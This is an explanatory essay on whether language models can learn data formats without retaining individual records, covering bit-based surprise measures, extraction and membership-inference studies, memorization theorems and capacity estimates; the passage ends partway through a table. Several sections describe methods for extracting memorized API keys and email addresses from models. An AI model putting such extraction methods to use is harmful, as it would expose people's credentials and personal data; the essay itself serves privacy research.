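# Can a Language Model Learn the Form of Data Without Retaining the Data?

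## What it means to learn a format and not its instances

Large language models learn to continue text by training on enormous collections of it. Those collections include names, home addresses, phone numbers, passwords and access keys, some of which their owners never meant to share. A model trained on them can learn what phone numbers look like in general, and it can also retain a particular person's number. Researchers call the retention of particular training examples *memorization*, and they study it mostly because it affects privacy, security and copyright. Whether a model can learn the general pattern without retaining particular numbers depends partly on how it is trained. It also depends on what "the pattern" means, because a model that has learned the pattern well will produce convincing numbers whether or not it has retained any real ones.

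### How a language model scores text

A model handles text as tokens, which range from single characters to entire words and come from a vocabulary of tens of thousands to a few hundred thousand (Speicher, Khan and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding Memorisation in LLMs*). Given the text so far, the model outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. To generate text, software picks a token using those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Always picking the most probable token is called greedy decoding.

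The same probabilities also give a score to text that already exists. For a prompt p and a continuation made of tokens y₁ to yₙ, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, write the probability of the continuation as a product:

P(y₁ … yₙ | p) = P(y₁ | p) × P(y₂ | p, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | p, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

During training, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens at each position in its training data. The penalty at each position, called the log-loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to reduce the average penalty.

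With base-2 logarithms, the penalty is measured in bits, and we can call it *surprise*. A token with probability one half has 1 bit of surprise, a token with probability 1 in 1,024 has 10, and a token with probability 1 has none. The surprise of a whole string is the sum of the surprise of its tokens, because a logarithm turns a product into a sum. A compression method called arithmetic coding can use a model's probabilities to store a string in roughly as many binary digits as the string has bits of surprise. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) base their measurements on this fact in *How much do language models memorize?*

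A model can lower its log-loss on every phone number, including numbers outside the training data, by learning that ten digits tend to follow the word "phone". It can also store one number, which lowers the loss on that number alone. Log-loss doesn't distinguish legitimate learning from a leak, so that distinction requires a separate criterion.

*Form* is what many examples of a kind share, and *content* is what is left in one example for a reader who already knows the form. Measured in bits, an example's content is its surprisal to a reader who has learned everything the other examples have in common but has never seen this one. A model has retained content to the extent that the example's surprisal under the model is lower than that. Morris and colleagues define this formally, but simple arithmetic is enough for a single case.

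### One key, worked through

Software that uses Google's services, such as its maps, identifies itself with an API key. Microsoft's *Google API key*, a reference page for tools that search documents for leaked credentials, gives the format as the characters "AIza" followed by 35 more, with no checksum. Each of the 35 can be an uppercase or lowercase letter, a digit, a dash or an underscore, so there are 64 possibilities per character. Suppose Google draws each of the 35 characters at random.

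A model that has learned only the format can do no better than give each symbol a probability of 1/64. That is 6 bits of surprise per symbol, and 35 × 6 = 210 bits for the key. (The opening "AIza" adds almost nothing after a line of code that asks for a maps key.) There are 2²¹⁰ possible keys, about 1.6 × 10⁶³. If a model has retained one key and gives each correct symbol a probability of 0.99, the total surprise for that key is about half a bit, and the model will write the key out correctly seven times in ten.

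If both models complete a configuration file that breaks off after "AIza", each writes 35 permissible symbols, and a person can't tell from the two files which one contains a working key. The models differ in the probability they assign to the real key, which is 0.7 for the one that memorized it and 2⁻²¹⁰ for the one that learned only the format.

A model that has learned only the format is very unlikely to give a randomly drawn key a high probability by luck. Its probabilities must add up to 1, so at most 2¹⁹⁰ different strings can have a probability of 2⁻¹⁹⁰ or more, and those make up about a millionth of all possible keys. A random key the model never saw therefore has at most a one-in-a-million chance of needing at least 20 bits fewer than the expected 210. Seeing other keys doesn't improve those odds, since each key is independent of the rest. Form and content are therefore sharply separated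 for random strings, because any sizeable shortfall from 210 bits has to come from the key itself. Real models split keys into tokens of one or several characters, which changes how the bits are distributed along the string but cannot bring the average for unseen keys below 210.

Even here, how much of a key counts as form is a question of fact. On Google's forum, the developer Ali_Shouman refers to the older format as "AIzaSy" in *New API keys generated with "AQ." prefix don't work with REST endpoint*. If all such keys share the extra "Sy", a model trained on many of them would learn those two characters as form, leaving 33 × 6 = 198 bits of content in each key. Formats also change. Google set September 2026 as the month when its Gemini service starts rejecting these standard keys in favour of a new type. The bit count measures how much there is to retain but not how much harm retention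 does. Google's *Understanding API key leaks* points out that keys beginning "AIza" are generally public and are used to count usage or identify an application.

The contrast between the two imaginary models also appears within real ones. In *Decoding Secret Memorization in Code LLMs Through Token-Level Characterization*, Nie, Xu and colleagues (2024) had the code-writing model StarCoder2-15B fill in keys missing from files. They then tested each key on the live service or searched for it on the code-sharing site GitHub, and compared 100 Google keys that proved real with 100 that proved fake. All 200 had the right format, partly because the researchers blocked any token that would have broken it. By the tenth token, the token probabilities in the real keys had settled above 0.9, while in many of the fakes they were scattered between 0 and 0.9.

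### Form first, content later

A model can also learn form before content. Speicher and colleagues trained several models on one string of 1,024 random letters for 100 passes. After about eight passes, Pythia-1B spread nearly all its probability evenly over the letters that occur in the string, so it predicted the next letter about as well as a random guess from that alphabet would. The spread narrowed only afterwards, as the model memorized which letter stood where. The larger Llama 2 13B skipped the early stage because it could work out the alphabet from about 100 tokens of the string. A model can therefore get the form from a prompt instead of from training.

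Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, saw the same order with something closer to personal data. They trained a small model on generated biographies of invented people, each with a birth date, birthplace, university, subject, employer and home city. They compared its loss with that of an ideal model that has the overall frequency of every birthplace and employer but no information about which person each belongs to. The trained model reached that loss quickly and stayed there for a period nearly proportional to the number of people. Its loss then began to fall further as it learned which facts belonged to which person.

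So there is a stretch of training in which a model has learned the pattern but nothing about the individual people. Stopping training during this plateau would be harder with real data. Every example in these experiments appeared equally often, but in a real collection one key may appear in hundreds of files and another in only one. Zucchet and colleagues found that the plateau shortens when some individuals appear much more often than others. A model stopped early enough to avoid retaining the rare examples may therefore have already retained the common ones.

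### From random keys to common names

Most personal data have more structure than a key. The table runs from data whose instances are separate from their pattern to data whose instances make up the pattern. The figures for the address and the first name are illustrative.

| Item | What the form supplies | Surprise that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Google API key | Prefix, length, permitted symbols | 210 bits |
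| Ten-digit phone number with random digits | Length, digits only | About 33 bits |
| Work email, given the owner's name and the firm's domain | The usual ways of building an address from a name | 0 to about 3 bits |
| Street address, in a town with 100,000 of them | Street names, numbering, postcodes | About 17 bits |
| First name that one person in 100 bears | The list of names and how common each is | About 7 bits |

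A phone number is like a short random key in which each digit carries log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits of information. Real numbers are somewhat less random because area codes follow geography. A prompt that mentions the owner's town may therefore reveal three digits, or about 10 bits. Such a hint is called a *cue*, and one has to subtract its bits when measuring how much of the number the model has memorized.

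The cue supplies nearly all the information in a work email address. *Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?* (Huang, Shao and Chang, 2022) studied addresses from the Enron Corporation's emails, a public research dataset. It lists 28 ways of turning a name into the part before the @ sign, ten of them for an owner with one first name and one last name. Choosing among ten equally common patterns takes 3.3 bits. If the firm has a single rule, as Enron did with first name, dot, last name, no bits are needed. This holds only for addresses that follow a pattern, which were a little more than half of those in the data. An address made of a nickname and two digits contains information that the cue doesn't supply.

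Anybody can read a street address off a map. The town determines the list of streets, and the street largely determines the postcode, so a model that knows the geography can write real addresses without having retained any personal record. An address on its own contains almost no information about a person. In a town with 100,000 addresses, it takes about 17 bits to specify which one belongs to a particular person, and those bits are information about that person.

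The distinction between form and instances doesn't hold for common first names. The pattern a model needs to learn is the list of names itself, including Maria, James and Wei, and how often each occurs. Removing the names would leave nothing of the form except perhaps a capital letter, whereas the format of a key can be kept without any particular key. A surname that belongs to a single family is different, because a model that spells it correctly has probably retained something from a text about that family. There is no natural cutoff between a name shared by a million people and one shared by four.

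Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, give the example of a model that completes "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe". The sentence may well occur in the training data, but "John Doe" is a stock placeholder, and the model would give it a fair probability in many other contexts. They tested whether the continuations of training passages stay probable after unrelated openings from the same data. For the largest Llama and OPT models in their study, between 55% and 90% of the sequences that earlier methods label memorized had continuations that stayed probable. However, a stock phrase that a model has stored word for word would also stay probable after unrelated openings. The test therefore removes text that is not specific to its context, some of which the model may still have stored.

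Longer boilerplate raises the same difficulty. *Form* covers anything that enough examples share, so a legal disclaimer at the foot of ten thousand emails counts as form. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) attributes the memorization it measures in email and conversation data largely to duplicated and templated text. A researcher who counts verbatim copies in a set of emails may therefore be counting template text more often than the messages themselves.

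### The string, the link and the rule

A model can output a person's correct email address in several ways, which call for different remedies. It may have retained the *string*, so that it produces the address after the words that preceded it in training. It may have retained the *link* between the person and the address, so that the name is enough to elicit the address, however the question is phrased. Or it may have *inferred* the address from the name and a rule, which it can do without ever having seen the address.

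Huang and colleagues tested whether language models link names to email addresses or only memorize the text in which they appear. They used 3,238 pairs of names and addresses, leaving out addresses at Enron's own domain because their regular pattern made them too easy to guess. The models were from the GPT-Neo family, whose training data included the Enron emails. When prompted with the 200 tokens that came before the address in the training data, the largest model gave the right address 8.8% of the time. When prompted with "the email address of [name] is", it was right once in 3,238 attempts. A prompt that imitated the header of a forwarded message raised its accuracy to 1.24%, but the same prompt without the header's opening words got no addresses right. Those words should not have mattered if the model had linked names to addresses, so it had mostly memorized strings of text.

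Then they supplied the domain, along with five other people's addresses at the same firm, and the model's score jumped to 37%. That increase isn't alarming, because a simple control program scored 47% with no training data. The program finds the most common pattern among the five examples and applies it to the new name.

These were small models, with at most 2.7 billion parameters, and success generally rose with size, so larger models may not share their weakness at links. The distinction still matters for prevention. Deleting a person's emails from the training data can keep a model from retaining the string or the link, but the model can learn the rule just as well from any colleague's address. Links are the most serious for privacy because a stranger who has only the name can use them. Testing for links requires changing the wording. Zucchet and colleagues scored their model on biographies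 of people it had seen in training, written in sentences it had not seen, so that it could not answer correctly just by recalling a particular sentence.

### Why outputs mislead in both directions

Most of the research uses two kinds of test. One is *extraction*, which means getting a model to output a memorized training sequence, often by prompting it with the words that came before. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) count a completion as extraction only if it matches the target text and there is proof that the text was in the training data.

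*Membership inference* means deciding from a model's behaviour whether a given example was in its training data. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) found in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* that a strong version of this attack did only modestly better than chance on conventionally trained models of up to a billion parameters. The attack's success did not correlate with extraction.

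A plausible output is weak evidence of retention, because a model that has learned only the format can also produce one. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, requesting a day and month and only if it knew. It answered 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01, which are all in the requested format and all wrong. A model cannot work out one person's birthday from other people's, so if it has not retained the date and does not decline to answer, it can only guess a date in the right format.

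A correct output may be weak evidence that a model retained its training data, depending on how many bits of information the output contains. A blind guess at a birthday is right about once in 365 tries, so one correct birthday among a few hundred questions is no evidence of retention, but an API key has too many possible values to guess by luck. Long strings can also contain little information. Morris and colleagues point to a training example that states the value of 2¹⁰⁰, a 31-digit number that a model that can multiply could output without having seen it.

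Liu and colleagues trained a model on ordinary text, collected the training sequences that it completed word for word, deleted those sequences from the data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of them. When they also deleted partial matches, the figure fell to about 1%. Most of the 40% therefore came from near-copies that the first deletion had missed, so the model had in effect seen the text. Some of the remainder were patterns, such as counting sequences, that a model can continue by rule. Ruling out such explanations requires a comparison with similar text that the model never saw, and Cooper and colleagues consider no claim of extraction valid without one.

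Cooper and colleagues stress that a failed extraction does not show that a sequence was missing from the training data, or even that the model has not memorized it, since a model can encode a sequence that no prompt reliably brings out. Huang's results show how much extraction depends on the prompt. The same model produced one correct address from the plain statement and 285 when given the original context.

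Suppose, for example, that training has lowered a model's surprisal on one key from 210 bits to 40. The model then holds 170 of the 210 bits needed to specify the key. Someone sampling from the model would still have to draw about a trillion completions to see the key once, and would reasonably report that nothing had leaked. But someone with a list of candidate keys and access to the model's probabilities could pick out the real one immediately.

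## Theory: when accurate prediction requires keeping individual examples

Several theorems describe tasks on which any learner that keeps no information about individual examples predicts less accurately than one that does. The theorems cover every learning method, so even a better method couldn't discard this information without losing accuracy on those tasks. How far the theorems apply to names and keys depends on their premises, above all on how rare each kind of example is.

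### Kinds that appear once

Many collections have a *long tail*, meaning that a large share of their items belong to rare kinds. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) asked what a learner should do with an example that is the only one of its kind in the training data.

Feldman's model has N kinds of example, or subpopulations, each with a correct label. The learner receives n random labelled examples, and its error is the probability that it mislabels a new example from the same source. For many kinds, the learner can't work out the label from the labels of other kinds. It also doesn't know how common each kind is, although it may know the general spread of frequencies.

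Suppose the kinds are firms, and the label is whether a firm puts a dot between first and last names in its email addresses. Each firm decided by tossing a coin. Half of all addresses come from 500 mid-sized firms, each accounting for one address in a thousand, and the other half come from 500,000 tiny firms, each accounting for one in a million. In a sample of 1,000 addresses, about 184 mid-sized firms and 500 tiny ones will appear exactly once. A learner that keeps the rule of every firm it has seen, and guesses for the rest, gets about 34% of new addresses wrong, which is the lowest error rate possible. If it discards the rules of the 684 firms it saw once, it gets about 43% wrong.

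Nearly all of that loss comes from the 184 mid-sized firms. If the learner forgot only the tiny ones, it would lose a fortieth of a percentage point. But it can't tell from the sample which of the 684 firms are tiny, so it has to keep all of their rules to be sure of keeping the useful ones.

Feldman's theorem turns this into a formula:

error ≥ best possible error + τ₁ × (expected number of once-seen examples the learner gets wrong)

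Here τ₁ is the average frequency of the kinds that turn up once. A kind with frequency α turns up exactly once with a probability proportional to α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹, so

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

where E averages over the kinds. The full theorem adds similar terms for examples seen twice, three times and so on. The proof rests on the fact that labels carry no information about frequencies, so each once-seen example that the learner gets wrong costs it, on average, a share τ₁ of all future predictions. For the firms, τ₁ is about 0.27/n. Guessing gets 342 of the 684 wrong, and 342 × 0.27/1,000 gives the loss of 9 percentage points.

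Feldman's main numerical case uses the Zipf distribution, in which the second most common kind is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. With 50,000 kinds and 50,000 examples, about 17% of the examples are the only ones of their kind, and τ₁ is about 0.47/n. If there are ten equally common labels and the learner can only guess the labels of these once-seen examples, its error is about 7 percentage points above the best possible error of about 15%.

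The result requires a long tail in which some of the kinds seen once are common enough to appear again. If only the tiny firms existed, the sample would be full of firms seen once, but a learner could forget all their rules and lose almost no accuracy because it would rarely meet those firms again. Feldman proves that the loss is negligible whenever no kind has a frequency near 1/n.

Fitting an example is also different from memorizing it. Feldman measures how much a learner memorizes an example's label as the probability that it predicts the label correctly after training on the full data, minus the same probability after training without that example. A learner can fit an example perfectly and score zero on this measure if the other examples determine the label.

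A learner that needs to keep rare examples will also keep some errors in the data. When an example appears only once and its label is probably right, the learner does best to accept the label, so it will sometimes accept a wrong one. The survey *SoK* (2023) notes that mislabelled examples look statistically the same during training as useful examples of rare kinds. It adds that only some of the memorized examples have a significant effect on any test example, as one would expect if many of them resemble the tiny firms.

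Experiments on images support the theory. Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang later found that removing memorized examples from the training data significantly lowered accuracy. They also found many pairs of unusual images, one in the training set and one in the test set, where the model's accuracy on the test image depended on having memorized the training image. In 2017, Arpit and colleagues reduced networks' ability to fit random labels with little harm to performance on true ones, which seems to conflict with the theory. Feldman replies that nearly all of those networks still fitted the true training labels almost perfectly while scoring at most 78% on the test set, so they were still memorizing.

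### Why irrelevant details come along

In the firms example, the learner needs to keep one bit per firm and can forget whose address it saw. Feldman's theorem therefore doesn't show that a model has to retain any personal content. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2020) identifies tasks where a model has to retain nearly everything.

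One of the paper's tasks is a simplified version of next-word prediction. There are n equally common subpopulations, each with its own hidden reference string of d random bits. An example consists of a subpopulation's identifier, the opening part of its string up to a random length, and the next bit, which is the label. The learner sees n such examples and then has to predict the next bit for new openings.

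With as many examples as subpopulations, about 37% of the examples are the only ones from their subpopulation. In a test on one of these subpopulations, the training example contains the bit the model needs if the fresh opening is no longer than the one in training. Otherwise, the model can only guess. Each case arises about half the time, so even the best learner gets about a quarter of these tests wrong.

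The length of the fresh opening is random, so the learner may be tested on any bit of the training example. A learner that has discarded a bit must guess when tested on it, which lowers its accuracy below the best possible. It can't store a summary instead, because no shorter description preserves all of the random bits.

Brown and colleagues turn this argument into a bound. A learner whose error is within ε of the best possible must retain at least a fraction 1 − h(2eε) of the information in the once-seen examples, where e is about 2.718 and h(p) is the uncertainty, in bits, of a coin that lands heads with probability p. A learner within one percentage point of the best possible error must retain about 70% of that information, and one within a tenth of a point must retain about 95%.

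The bits retained so far are useful because they belong to the reference string. Brown and colleagues then add noise by randomly flipping some of the bits in each example. The flips in one example don't help predict anything else, but a learner with only one copy of the string can't tell which bits are wrong, so it has to keep the errors too. Suppose that one bit in ten is wrong and the reference strings are 1,000 bits long. Someone who knew every reference string would still need about 235 bits to specify the errors in an average example. As the learner's accuracy approaches the best possible, it retains nearly all of those 235 bits.

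Those 235 bits are content in the strict sense. Brown and colleagues define their measure the same way, as the information about the training data that the model gives an observer who already knows the distribution that produced the data. When frequencies vary as they do among the firms, a learner must keep even the details of examples that it could have ignored with almost no loss of accuracy.

Their other task is closer to image labelling. Each cluster fixes a few of d bits and leaves the rest random, and the learner must name the cluster that a fresh example came from. With one example per cluster, the learner can't tell the fixed bits from the random ones, so it has to keep information about most of the bits. Brown and colleagues also trained simple classifiers and neural networks on synthetic data of this kind. An attacker using only the trained classifier's outputs recovered on average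 more than 97% of the bits in examples that appeared only once in training. The theorem doesn't guarantee that such an attack is practical, because it concerns how much information a model holds, not how easily someone can extract it.

### How more examples reduce what a model must keep

Suppose a clinic's record numbers have twelve characters, some identifying the clinic and the others the patient. A learner that has seen only one record number can't tell which characters are which, so the safest way to recognize the clinic's future numbers is to keep all twelve. After three record numbers the structure is clear, because a position filled at random from 36 letters and digits matches in all three only about once in 1,300 cases. The learner can then keep the clinic's characters and drop the patients'.

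Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025), in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, worked out how quickly the need to memorize falls as the number of examples grows. They object that the earlier clustering bound covers only one task, with binary data and one example per cluster. In their setting, a learner sees n examples of a kind and must then tell new examples of that kind from background noise. They measure *excess memorization*, the information the model holds about the examples beyond what it holds about the kind itself.

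Their argument is that a fresh example resembles the training examples only weakly, so anything computed from the training set contains at most a small fraction, ρ, as much information about the fresh example as about the training set. A model needs some minimum of information about the fresh example to classify it better than chance, so it must hold about 1/ρ times that minimum about the training set. Only part of this can be knowledge of the kind of example, and the rest is excess information about the training set. With a single training example of d features, ρ is about 1/d, so the model has to hold on the order of d bits about that example.

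The table gives the excess for three tasks, leaving out constant and logarithmic factors.

| Task | Excess memorization with n examples | Where the result holds |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical features scattered around a hidden centre | d/n bits | Matching learner known for n up to about √d |
| Noisy copies of a hidden string of bits | d/n bits, then almost none | The drop comes at about √d × log d examples |
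| A few fixed bits among random ones (Brown and colleagues' clusters) | d/4ⁿ bits | n up to about log d |

These totals cover all n examples. In the task with numerical features, going from one example to ten cuts the total tenfold and the average per example a hundredfold. In the task with fixed bits among random ones, each additional example cuts the total by a factor of four. Feldman and colleagues explain that more data lets a learner average out the incidental details of each example and keep only the features that matter most. For the numerical task, they conclude that more data is the only way to reduce memorization without losing accuracy.

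Their results also show that memorization can be necessary even when few examples are the only one of their kind. With k equally common kinds and somewhat more than k examples, say k log k, hardly any kind has just one example, and the bound from Brown and colleagues is no longer useful. But for the numerical task and the noisy strings, a learner that does clearly better than chance must still memorize an amount of information comparable to the whole dataset, up to logarithmic factors. A few examples of each kind may therefore not be enough for a model to predict well without retaining them.

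### Invented facts and calibrated models

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves a lower limit on how often a calibrated language model invents facts. A model is calibrated if the statements it generates with a given probability have that same probability, on average, in real text.

They assume that each training document states at most one fact and that everything in the training data is true. The facts are arbitrary, so knowing some of them doesn't help in guessing the others, as with what a stranger had for lunch last Tuesday. Far more false statements than true ones are possible, and no unseen statement is much likelier than the rest. In the simplest version of the theorem, the following then holds for at least 99% of training sets:

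invention rate ≥ once-seen share − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts / possible false ones) − 7/√n

The once-seen share is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by the number of documents n. It appears in the bound because of the Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953. Good showed that the share of a sample made up of items seen once is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of the training documents contain a fact found in no other document, then about 20% of future documents will contain a fact that the training data lack. A calibrated model must give about that much probability to statements absent from its training data. Almost all of those statements are false, and the model can't distinguish the true ones from the rest.

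Randomly drawn API keys fit these assumptions well. Suppose a million documents each contain one working key, and 200,000 of the keys each appear in only one document. There are so many possible false keys that the third term is negligible, and 7/√n is 0.7 percentage points. A perfectly calibrated model will then invent at least 19% of the keys it writes without a prompt.

This result doesn't limit what a model has retained, because two very different models satisfy it. Kalai and Vempala describe one that memorizes every fact in its training data. Applied to the keys, it would output a real one 80% of the time and a random string in the right format otherwise. This model is calibrated, or very nearly so, and about 20% of the keys it outputs are fake even though it has retained every key in its training data. The other model has learned only the format and gives every possible key the same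 probability. It is also calibrated by their definition, and almost all the keys it outputs are fake. Calibration therefore doesn't require a model to retain anything, and a model that outputs fake keys may still have retained real ones. Log-loss favours the memorizing model, because the loss is lower when a model gives extra probability to keys that will come up again.

The bound has exceptions that matter in practice. There is no statistical reason for a model to invent facts that follow from a rule, such as sums, or facts that usually appear more than once, such as the titles of published books. Kalai and Vempala suggest that invented references may have other causes, such as a model's limited capacity. Kalai and colleagues add that invention is inevitable only for base models, which have had only the initial training on text. These models tend to be calibrated because training would usually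 have rescaled their probabilities already if doing so lowered the loss. Later training can teach a model to decline to answer, but this makes it less calibrated.

*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) found that a model can invent more false information when it retains less because training limited the influence of each example.

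### Common formats, rare formats and individual people

None of these theorems implies that learning a common format requires keeping any particular record. If a developer removes one of a million Google keys from the training data, the model will still learn the format from the others, so by Feldman's measure it does not memorize the format from that one key. A learner might not need any real keys. Brown and colleagues point out that a learner who already knew the exact distribution could ignore the training data and still predict as well as possible. A page of documentation supplies much of that knowledge for the format of a key.

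The random characters in each key are independent of those in other keys, so retaining them improves prediction only if the same key appears again. Developers copy files, so some keys that appear once in the training data will reappear in new code. Each key then acts as its own kind of example in Feldman's sense, and a model that has forgotten these keys will predict new code slightly less well. Under log-loss, the penalty is large, about 210 bits for each reappearance. But hardly anyone wants a model that is good at predicting other people's keys. The theorems define accuracy over all the data, including the sensitive strings, and a developer who doesn't value accuracy on those strings can give it up without losing anything useful.

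Rare formats are harder to learn without retaining data. If the training data contain only one record from an obscure system, a model must keep something from that record to handle the next one. How much it must keep depends on whether it can separate the format from the rest of the record. A model that has learned the usual conventions for email addresses can store an unfamiliar firm's rule in a few bits after seeing one address, and discard the employee's name. It has no such background for the clinic's record number, so the safe course is to keep the characters specific to the patient too. The obvious remedy is to supply more examples from the same source, or artificial ones with the same structure.

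No such remedy exists for facts about individual people, such as birthdays. If only one document gives a person's birthday, a model can state it reliably only by retaining it. Developers may want a model to do this for a minor historical figure but not for a private citizen. A learner that sees one document about each may be unable to tell them apart, much as it couldn't tell the mid-sized firms from the tiny ones.

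The theorems also make simplifying assumptions that may not hold for real text. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) says it is unclear how far the results carry over to more typical datasets. Brown and colleagues assume that subpopulations are independent, which they concede is a significant simplification for natural language. They also match the number of examples to the number of subpopulations, so that many subpopulations appear only once. Feldman and colleagues connect their results to language models by arguing that similar contexts form clusters in a model's internal representation, but they acknowledge that real clusters may not have the simple shapes their proofs require.

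I think independence is the weakest of these assumptions for separating form from content. Brown and colleagues expect weaker versions of their result to hold without it, as long as examples mix useful and irrelevant information and the learner can't tell which is which. But a language model has often seen thousands of related formats before it encounters a new one, and can frequently tell. It will recognize a misspelling in a passage it has seen only once, whereas the learner in the theorem can't recognize a flipped bit. However, a model that can discard a detail may still keep it, because ordinary training doesn't penalize keeping unneeded details.

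## How many bits a model can hold, and what fills them

A language model has a finite number of parameters, so it can hold only a finite amount of information about individual examples. If that amount were small enough, a model trained on enough data would have no room for secrets such as a person's key. Morris and colleagues measured the limit in bits. Their result implies that a large model can hold only a small fraction of its training data, but the secrets in that data would fit in a small part of the model's capacity.

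### Separating memorization from generalization

Let X be the training data, Θ the process that generated it and Θ̂ the trained model. H(X) is the uncertainty about the data in bits, and H(X | Θ̂) is the uncertainty left for someone who has the model. The model therefore holds H(X) − H(X | Θ̂) bits about its data in total. Much of that is general knowledge, such as grammar or the format of a key. To remove it, Morris and colleagues compare two observers who both know the generating process, only one of whom also has the model:

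unintended memorization = H(X | Θ) − H(X | Θ, Θ̂)

The rest of the total is generalization.

Brown and colleagues had used the same quantity in their theorems. It averages over all the datasets and models that might have arisen, whereas an auditor has one of each. Morris and colleagues therefore replace uncertainty with the length of an example's shortest description. Nobody can compute that length exactly, so they estimate it from the model's probabilities, using the link between surprise and compression. A second model, called the reference model, stands in for the generating process. For a single example x, the estimate is

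memorized bits = log₂ max{p_model(x), p_ref(x)} − log₂ p_ref(x)

In the earlier example, the key's surprise fell from 210 bits to 40, so this gives 170 memorized bits. If the key is more surprising under the trained model than under the reference, the estimate is zero. When the examples are independent draws from the process, the sum of these amounts can't exceed the information the model holds about the whole dataset, which can't exceed the information in its parameters.

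The result depends heavily on the reference. For random strings the exact probabilities are known, but nobody knows the process that generates web text. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) notes that a model can assign a text more probability than the reference does because it has learned reusable structure better, because it saw that text, or both. If the reference is poor at programming, a good coding model will seem to have memorized code that it predicts well through general programming skill.

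The estimate can also be too low. For text, Morris and colleagues used references trained on larger collections that included the smaller model's training data. If such a reference has retained 100 bits of the key, the key's surprise under the reference is 110 bits instead of 210, and the estimate for the trained model drops from 170 bits to 70.

Setting negative values to zero also hides some learning. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) applies the measure to adapters, small sets of extra parameters that developers train while leaving the original model unchanged. The data were random sequences of 704 bits each. Before training, Qwen2.5-0.5B needed 1,068 bits to encode such a sequence. Training on the largest dataset lowered this to about 840 bits for sequences outside the training set, so the adapter had learned something about the form of the data. But every training sequence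 still took at least 704 bits, so the measured memorization was zero, even though the adapter may have partly learned some of them.

### Filling a model with random strings

To find the limit, Morris and colleagues trained models on data with no patterns to generalize. The models had between 100,000 and 20 million parameters, and the data consisted of 64-token sequences, with each token drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token therefore carried 11 bits, and each sequence carried 704. The models stored small datasets completely. With larger datasets, the total information stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. They take this as the models' *capacity*, the most information about training data that a model can store.

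The amount of information stored by one model with 6.9 million parameters levelled off at about 25 million bits, enough for some 36,000 complete sequences. When trained on more sequences than that, a model stored roughly the same total but less about each sequence.

The models stored each parameter as a 16-bit number. Doubling this to 32 bits raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra bits held no additional data. The estimate also predicted how much a model would memorize when the researchers changed the sequence length or the vocabulary, with an average error below 2%. It is still a lower bound, because training may miss a more efficient way of storing the data.

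These models had unusually good opportunities to memorize. Training ran for a million steps with 2,048 sequences in each, so in a dataset of 36,000 sequences, each one appeared more than 50,000 times. The experiment measures how much a model can hold, but provides little evidence of how much a model memorizes from a text it is trained on only once.

### What changes with real text

Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment with FineWeb, a public collection of web text whose makers had already removed many duplicates. Cutting the text into 64-token sequences created new duplicates, 1% to 2% of the total, which they also removed. They then gave each model the first 32 tokens of a sequence and checked whether greedy decoding reproduced the rest.

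With very small training sets, the models completed every training sequence correctly. As the training sets grew, the rate fell but levelled off above zero, at almost exactly the rate for 10,000 test sequences the models had never seen. So ordinary prediction could explain the successful extractions in the largest datasets. Extraction is still good evidence of memorization when its rate is clearly higher than the rate on unseen text.

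A dataset with equal rates overall can also contain exceptions. Random strings of equal length are about equally hard to store, and the models compressed them to similar degrees, but compression of real text varied far more. In a 20-million-parameter model trained on more English text than it could hold, the most memorized sequences were typically those with the rarest words. All but three of the top twenty contained Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew. The model could reproduce one whole Japanese sequence from a single token. This fits Feldman's theory, since a Japanese sentence in an English collection is a rare kind of example. A key resembles such a sentence in one respect, because the surrounding text does little to predict its characters.

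Arnold (2025), in *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension*, found that models were less likely to reproduce complex sequences word for word than simple ones, among sequences with fewer than ten copies in the training data. Arnold tested GPT-Neo models of up to about 6 billion parameters on 1,000 training sequences, using a geometric measure of each sequence's complexity. The result looks like the opposite of the earlier finding, but the two are compatible because the earlier finding is about stored bits and Arnold's is about exact completions. A simple sequence may need only a few stored bits to be reproduced exactly.

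### Why the estimates range from 0.8 to 3.6 bits

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, had earlier found a capacity of about 2 bits per parameter. They trained models on invented biographies much like those Zucchet and colleagues used. Each person's facts, excluding the name, carried about 48 bits. They counted only the information in the names and facts, not in the wording around them. Models trained on each fact 1,000 times stored about 2 bits per parameter, and those trained on it 100 times stored about 1. The models could use this knowledge to answer questions, so it included the links between people and their facts as well as particular strings.

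Three studies from 2026 add estimates. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) used random facts of the form "Paris, capital of, France" and looked for the smallest model that could learn them all. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) had models with roughly 5,500 to 21,000 parameters memorize random labels. The adapter study used random sequences like those of Morris and colleagues.

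| Study | What the researchers counted | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | All tokens of random sequences | About 3.6 |
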